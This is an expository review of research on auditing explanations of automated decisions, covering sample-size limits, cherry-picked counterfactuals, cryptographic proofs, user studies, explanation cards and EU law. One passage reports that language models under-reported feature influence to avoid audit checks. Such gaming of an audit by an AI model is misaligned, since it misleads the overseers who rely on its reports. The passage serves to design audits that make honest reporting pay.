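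Part of the gap comes from the strict tolerances, which require the auditor to distinguish an error rate of 9.9% from one of 10.1%. If the auditor only needed to distinguish 5% from 15%, and accepted an error of 5 percentage points in the final share, the audit would take at most about 4 billion cases at a locality of 1 in 100,000, and at most about 4 million at 1 in 100. Locality is also a pessimistic measure, because a single unusual applicant with a tiny region can determine it, even though leaving that applicant out would hardly change the estimate.

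An auditor cannot always make up for small regions by combining weak evidence from many of them. Suppose every explanation from one lender is wrong for 10% of its region, while at another lender half the explanations are perfect and half are wrong for 20% of their regions. If an explanation counts as wrong when it fails for more than 15% of its region, the first lender has no wrong explanations and the second has 50%. But an auditor who can test each explanation on only one applicant will find about 10% disagreement at both, however many explanations the sample includes. Two applicants per region would reveal the difference, since both tests would fail 1% of the time at the first lender and 2% at the second. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof uses pairs of models that are much harder to tell apart. At a tolerance of 0.01, even 23 cases in every region would provide no information about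 which model the lender used.

### Why more features make it worse

When an explanation covers a range of values on each of many features, few people fall within all the ranges, even if each range is wide. Suppose the features are independent and each range covers half of all applicants. With three features, one applicant in eight falls within all the ranges, and with 20, about one in a million does.

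Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a stronger result for an artificial dataset whose points lie on three concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the opposite class. A linear rule can follow the curve of the spheres only over a small area. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation of a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 20, that maximum is about one data point in 1.2 billion.

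The spheres show only a possible case, which may not be typical. A lender could use a linear model with 20 features and still give one explanation that was correct for everybody, so the number of features matters only when the model's behaviour forces the regions to be small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that small regions are normal for images, because a saliency map is so specific to one picture that its implied rule would hardly work for any other, but they didn't measure how local real explainers are. They also accept that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that groups of users are never in a position to audit explanations.

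*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim et al., 2026) supports the negative result with tighter bounds for a related problem, estimating the average decision in the region around each case, which covers auditing anchors. The required sample size depends partly on how many cases have regions that contain both approvals and rejections but don't contain one another, so auditing many small, separate regions takes a large sample.

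Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only option is to give the auditor more access, to the model's parameters or even its training data. With access to the model, the auditor could run ablation tests and compute explanations independently, without waiting for similar applicants to appear. But Bressan and colleagues show that even someone who knows the model's decision for every possible case may be unable to estimate the regional averages, because these also depend on how common each kind of applicant is. An auditor therefore needs representative data as well as the model.

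### When explanations save queries

Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model uses a particular feature, such as gender. Without explanations, the auditor can query pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature. If the decision differs in 1% of such pairs, the auditor needs 299 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding a difference.

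With counterfactual explanations and a linear model, a single query is enough to find the relative weights of the features, because the nearest input with the opposite decision always lies along the direction of the model's weights. For the rejected applicant, who is 7 points short, the nearest approved applicant has an income of 50.7, debt of 38.9 and 6.9 years in the job. The changes of +0.72, −1.15 and +2.86 are in the same proportion as the weights 0.5, −0.8 and 2, and a feature that the model ignored would not have changed.

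For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path through the tree as the explanation and counted the queries needed to find a feature the tree contained. The table gives averages over 1,000 audits of trees with a maximum depth of 15.

| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype (forests) | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
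| Credit (defaults) | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Confirming that a tree doesn't contain the feature would take longer, because the auditor would have to explore the whole tree. Anchors save queries less reliably. In the worst case they save none, although typical anchors more than halved the number needed on the Adult data.

These results don't contradict the lower bound, since the two papers make different assumptions.

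| | Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg | Yadav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the explanations right about the model? | Does the model use this feature? |
| Model owner | possibly dishonest | truthful |
| Cases | a random sample | the auditor's choice |
| Type of model | unknown | known, such as linear |
| Explanation method | unknown | agreed beforehand |

An outside audit depends most on the owner's honesty. Yadav and colleagues concede that an auditor can't detect an owner who answers every query from a different model, and they suggest that a trusted third party hold the model. If only the explanations are false, checking them can take more samples than the explanations save. By Yadav and colleagues' formula, verifying an anchor's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples, compared with 299 pairs for an audit without explanations.

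The single-query audit also requires the exact nearest counterfactual. Many programs instead return one that is only close, or one that avoids certain features, and an auditor can't conclude anything from the absence of gender in such an explanation.

### Choosing which explanation to show

A lender can give a true explanation for a rejection and still conceal another. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a rejected applicant who is correctly told that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man, but the lender did not tell her this, even though it claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes.

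Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked one under the criterion that the lender was supposed to use. This is hard to apply because the lender can choose the criterion afterwards. In one of their examples, the explanation with the fewest changes alters two features, income and gender. Another alters three (income, age and type of employment) but is slightly closer to the applicant on a standard measure of distance (1.025 against 1.044). A lender that wants to avoid mentioning gender can show the second explanation and say that it always ranks explanations by distance. They call this "omittance".

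The researchers tested detection on the Adult census data with DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals partly at random. They secretly rejected any explanation that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated rule was to choose the explanation closest to the original case, an auditor with the full code and random seeds could see that better explanations had existed. When the stated rule was to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, the first 10 cases showed no discrepancy, and only 8 of the first 100 did. At that rate, a random sample of 10 cases would miss the manipulation 43% of the time, and an auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching it.

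Without the seeds, quality metrics were of little help. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people, in which one run could change any feature and the other could change all but the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so the selective explanations looked better. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and removing some features can lead it to a simpler one. The restricted run did no better in the other 75 pairs, so the metric did carry some information about the restriction. But an auditor sees only one run, and different seeds often changed the scores by more than the restriction did. The experiment covers one dataset and mainly one search method, and chance would affect the scores less if the method always found the best counterfactual.

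Leaving gender out of an explanation can also be legitimate, because an applicant can't act on advice to change it. An explanation that gives the applicant good advice may still be poor evidence about discrimination, so an auditor needs to know whether the lender excluded any features and why.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Since metrics can't reliably expose selective reporting, Hinns and colleagues want auditors to check explanations against a specification fixed in advance. The specification would name the model, search method, ranking criterion, seeds and computing budget. The budget would be stated in search steps because a time limit gives different results on different hardware. A policy would determine the seeds so that a lender couldn't try several and keep the best. Fixing the specification in advance would also limit a hospital's freedom to pick a favourable explainer.

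By reproducing an explanation from the specification, an auditor can confirm that the lender followed the stated procedure, but can't tell whether the lender tried other specifications first. A lender could test many of them on last year's applicants and register the one that makes it look best. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend common standards for whole industries, such as banking.

Cryptography can enforce part of a specification while the model stays secret. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the lender publishes a code that commits it to one model without revealing the weights. For each decision, the lender then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which the applicant can check, that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The applicant contributes to the random numbers, so the lender can't rerun LIME until it likes the result. For networks with only two layers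 of 16 units, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it 0.12 seconds. The proof doesn't show whether LIME's explanation is faithful to the model.

Auditors should fix their own rules in advance too. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that report how much each part of an input influenced their answer. An auditor who can run only a few tests might check the parts that the model calls important, but a model can then avoid checks by reporting that no part had any influence. Suppose two parts each change the answer in half of all tests, the auditor can check one part with three tests, and the penalty is the squared gap between the reported and the measured influence. Under this rule, a truthful report of 0.5 for both parts has an average penalty of 0.083, because three tests give a noisy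 measurement, while a false report of zero for both has no penalty. If the auditor picks the part at random instead, the average penalty is still 0.083 for the truthful report but rises to 0.333 for the false one.

When Zhang and colleagues told five commercial language models the payoffs under different audit rules, the models switched almost completely between under-reporting and truthful reporting as the rule changed. Reserving even a small part of the audit budget for checks that don't depend on the report gives honest reporting a higher payoff than reporting nothing.

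### What each level of access allows

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box, gray-box and white-box access, each of which includes the one before. It has a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for material such as code and training data. The table adds the case of an auditor who can't choose the inputs.

| Access | What the auditor receives | Checks on explanations |
|---|---|---|
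| Supplied cases only | decisions and explanations | consistency within large regions; conflicts with the stated type of model |
| Black-box | outputs for chosen inputs | ablation; pairs that differ in one feature; an independent run of LIME |
| Gray-box | some internal information, such as probabilities | ablation that also measures changes in confidence |
| White-box | weights and all internal signals | gradient-based explainers; the parameter test |
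| Outside-the-box | training data, code and logs | the label test; reruns of the stated procedure; a search for unreported runs |

Even the auditor in the top row can catch some false claims. Suppose a lender says its model is linear, but tells one applicant that a higher income alone would have secured the loan and tells another that a lower income alone would have. At least one of these statements is false, because in a linear model a rise in income moves every applicant's score in the same direction.

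*Access Denied (2025)* argues that disputes over algorithm audit methods arise largely because auditors have too little access, and that better access would avoid them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, access to the most advanced AI systems still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box queries.

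## What the people who receive explanations can do with them

An auditor with enough access can check whether an explanation describes the model correctly, but a rejected applicant still has to make use of it. Developers usually assume that raising an explanation's faithfulness score will help people understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by varying only how correct the explanations were.

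Earlier studies had compared real explainers and found no clear link between their correctness scores and people's performance. On some image datasets, people did worse with explanations that scored better. But those explainers also differed in how complex their maps were, and people can often recognise a picture without any explanation.

### Predicting the model's answers

Baer and colleagues used abstract curves to rule out such help. Each curve was a random walk of 200 points, with a peak or valley spanning 30 points added somewhere along it. A simulated AI labelled the curve "A" if the added feature was a peak and "B" if it was a valley. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly find the added one unaided. A heat map showed them where it was, but they still had to work out which feature there determined the label.

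The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, first guessed the AI's label for 20 curves and saw the right answer after each. They then predicted its labels for 20 more curves without feedback, a task called forward simulation. The researchers divided them into four groups. One group's heat maps highlighted exactly the right stretch of the curve. For the other three, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was right. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

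| Correctness of the heat map | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. From 70% to 55%, the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. They interpret these results as a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference.

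The evidence for a threshold is weaker than it appears. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points in the first step and 8.1 in the second, which is also consistent with a steady decline. After the second step, accuracy was only 4.4 points above chance, so it could not have fallen another 10 points unless the heat maps had led people to the wrong answer more often than guessing would.

The more useful result for an auditor is that a heat map could be 70% right and still be almost useless. The 70% figure can't be transferred directly to other metrics. The same shift gives 0.70/1.30, or 0.54, by the overlap measure from the chest X-ray study. Nor should the 70% be read as a faithfulness correlation of 0.7.

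The averages hide large differences between participants. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, while many of the others did little better than guessing. With heat maps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Correct explanations therefore enabled some participants, but not all, to predict well. Of the 23 who did well, only 12 could name the rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported none. Across all groups, another 23 people described only the highlighting and never mentioned the curve beneath it.

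Asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them. In the group with 70% correct heat maps, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. Participants' ratings were almost unrelated to their accuracy except when the explanations were fully correct, and even then the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.43.

The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the worst heat maps were useless or harmful. Its simulated AI always followed the true rule, but a real model may rely on a shortcut.

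### Explanations that people agree with

Being able to use an explanation is different from accepting it. In *Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) propose a filter for predictions. When a prediction's explanation looks poor, the filter withholds the prediction and leaves the decision to a person. They trained the filter on judgements of earlier explanations and compared it with filters based on faithfulness, stability and complexity.

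The researchers used AUC to measure how well each filter separated good explanations from bad ones. The faithfulness filter scored 0.86 on data about customers who leave a company but only 0.42 on credit card data. Their own filter scored 0.92 and 0.87, respectively. They conclude that machine metrics can't predict whether users will agree with an explanation.

But these comparisons didn't involve any users. The researchers trained a second model to stand in for the expert and counted an explanation as poor if its correlation with the second model's explanation was below 0.25. A perfectly faithful explanation would therefore count as poor whenever the two models reasoned differently. The experiment shows that faithfulness metrics are a poor guide to whether two models reason alike, which they aren't meant to measure.

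Stradiotti and colleagues collected real ratings of explanations for a model that estimates the chance that a football shot becomes a goal. They recruited 175 people who knew the sport and obtained five ratings for each of 1,050 SHAP explanations. Their filter scored 0.63 on these ratings, compared with 0.51 for an earlier metric that also learns from human ratings. The filter was thus only moderately good at predicting people's opinions even though it was trained on them, partly because the raters often disagreed with one another. The researchers didn't test faithfulness, stability or complexity on the real ratings.

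Agreement is a form of plausibility, as in the comparisons with radiologists. If a wolf detector relies on snow, a filter based on agreement helps the user by withholding the prediction. But a developer looking for faults before release needs to see the explanations that the filter would remove.

### Explanations that rule nothing out

An explanation can be faithful and still give the recipient no new information. A lender could "explain" a score of 51 by repeating that the score is 51. This statement is true, depends on the model and applies to the right applicant. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a further requirement, that an explanation should narrow down what the model could be.

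Their definition starts with all the models that the recipient considers possible. Learning the prediction eliminates some of them, and learning the explanation may eliminate more. The explanation is informative if

R(models with this prediction and this explanation) < R(models with this prediction)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels. Eliminating a few models isn't enough to make an explanation informative, because the remaining ones may be just as flexible as before. For example, a decision tree's output is constant within each of its final branches, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An explanation that reports a gradient of zero eliminates only the trees that split exactly at the applicant's values, so it isn't informative.

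What recipients can do with an explanation depends greatly on what they already know. The rejected applicant in the loan example has an income of 50, debt of 40 and 4 years in the job, with SHAP attributions of +5, −8 and −2. If she knows that the model is linear and that the averages are 40, 30 and 5, she can divide each attribution by her distance from the average to get the weights 0.5, −0.8 and 2. These weights and her score of 51 determine the whole model, so she can work out that cutting her debt to 30 would raise her score to 59, one point more than she needs.

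If she doesn't know that the model is linear, she can't draw that conclusion from the same attributions. A second lender might use the same formula with one exception. For people with an income between 49 and 51 and between 3.5 and 4.5 years in the job, it subtracts 5 points if their debt is between 28 and 32 and adds 5 points if it is between 10 and 14. SHAP fills in hidden debts from all applicants, so if both ranges of debt are equally common among them, the two changes cancel out and the attributions are still +5, −8 and −2. But at this lender, cutting her debt to 30 would give her a score of only 54, and she would be rejected again. The attributions are exact for both lenders, and she can't tell from them which lender she is dealing with.

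Günther and colleagues prove that a SHAP explanation is never informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. This holds even for additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature, if each contribution can come from a tree of any depth. SHAP recovers those contributions faithfully, but a contribution's exact value at one point doesn't reveal its value at nearby points.

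The title of their paper makes the result sound broader than it is. Every real tree has a limited depth, and SHAP is informative for trees with a known limit. "Informative" is also a weak standard, because even a small reduction in complexity counts. In practice, recipients need to know something about the model besides the explanation. A developer could disclose how simple the model is, or state how far from the applicant's values the explanation remains valid. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative if the recipient has a guarantee that gradients vary only slowly nearby and knows a limit on how steep the model can be.

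### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, turns this idea into a format for recipients. An explanation card contains the explanation, the range in which it holds, and plain instructions on what to conclude from it. The provider has to do the checking because the recipient can't.

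They begin with what recipients are likely to assume. In their example, a bank rejects a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and tells her that she would need $14,000. She plans to save the difference over two years. Her plan depends on two assumptions:

- *Monotonicity.* Having more than $14,000, or a higher income, won't count against her.
- *Stability of the counterfactual.* The advice will still work when other details have changed, such as her age.

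She may also assume that the bank gives similar people similar advice, which the researchers call stability around the input. A counterfactual guarantees none of this, because it is correct as long as the bank would approve that one combination of values. The researchers prove that a counterfactual is informative about a model that could be arbitrarily complex if and only if at least one of the two kinds of stability holds.

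Their sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put in at least 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds regardless of housing and other loans, but only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in other features, such as job or number of dependants, could also lead to another rejection. The same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5.

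An applicant would never guess the condition about the checking account, and it may also help the bank notice an odd rule in its model. But an applicant aged 26 would want to know whether the advice still works after her next birthday, and the card leaves this out. The card also describes the current model, which the bank may have replaced by the time she applies again.

In the loan example, cards would show the difference between the two lenders that SHAP didn't show. The first lender could promise approval at any debt of 31.25 or less, as long as income and years in the job don't fall. The second could make that promise only for debts below 28.

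The card for SHAP is for a doctor, not a patient or an applicant. Suppose a model predicts heart disease, and age has an attribution of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient. A doctor who sees these attributions rise with age in a plot of many patients may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were older. In one of the researchers' examples, the attributions for age rise while the prediction for the patient falls, because changing his age also changes the attributions of other features, and the plot shows only one feature at a time.

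The card therefore adds a direct test. The provider takes the 50 most similar patients, changes each patient's age in the model, and plots the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as two lines. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as the effect of age. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning against that reading, though it doesn't correct the misleading explanation.

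The condition behind this test becomes harder to meet as features are added. Let ε be the largest average variance left in any feature's attribution once that feature's value is known. A sum of one-feature curves then matches the model locally with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. For ε = 0.01, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.3 points with three features and at most 2 points with 20.

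Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested the cards on people. They cite evidence that recipients find counterfactuals easier to understand as ranges than as single points, which is encouraging for the loan card. The SHAP card is more technical, and some participants in Baer and colleagues' study couldn't make sense of a much simpler display.

### What European law requires

European law gives several groups a right to explanations of automated decisions.

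| Rule | Who explains to whom | Content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | company responsible for a fully automated decision, to the person concerned | meaningful information about the logic involved | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive (2023), Article 18 | lender, to the consumer | clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic and risks of automated processing | 20 November 2026 |
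| AI Act, Article 13 | provider of a high-risk system, to the organisation using it | what the organisation needs to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | organisation using a high-risk system, to the person affected | the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, with a complication |

None of these rules prescribes an explanation metric, a pass mark or a particular explainer.

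The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR's requirement in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the assumptions people make about counterfactuals matter in practice. A lender could tell a rejected applicant that a debt of 31.25 would have secured the loan, but this would help her much more if the lender also gave the range in which it holds.

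In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies more time to comply with the AI Act, partly because technical standards were late. Article 13 now applies from December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which, according to the National Law Review, include credit assessment, and from August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

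Article 86's starting date is less clear. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on *Article 86*, which predates the amendment, gives 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the postponement covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Another firm, Steptoe, notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their old dates. Article 86 therefore seems to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed, so a rejected applicant may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

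Article 86 also has a narrow scope. It covers stand-alone systems, but not those that count as high-risk only because they are part of a medical device. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For many loan applicants, the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive will matter more.

In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current post-hoc explanations could satisfy the AI Act without additional information. The paper on cards suggests that providers could supply cards under Article 13, and that a bank could use them to write the explanation it must give under Article 86. These are the researchers' readings of the law. More specific requirements may come from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which are drafting technical standards for the Act. Once the EU has officially listed these standards, companies that follow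 them will be presumed to comply.

### From single cards to an audit report

An explanation card covers one decision, so an auditor needs a way to summarise thousands of them. Günther and colleagues cite saliency cards, an older format for images, as closely related. Saliency cards describe an explainer in general and help developers choose between methods, but they can't show a particular applicant how far to trust her explanation. A report on a deployed model would be broader than an explanation card and narrower than a saliency card, and it could count how often individual explanations are usable. For a lender, it could give the share of rejected applicants whose advice would still work if they were a year older and their income had changed by 5%.

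The report could also include a forward-simulation test with the people who will receive the explanations. One group would predict the model's decisions with explanations and another without them, a comparison that Baer and colleagues' study lacked. If scores varied as much as they did in the group with fully correct heat maps, an auditor would need about 240 people per group to estimate each group's average accuracy to within 3 percentage points.
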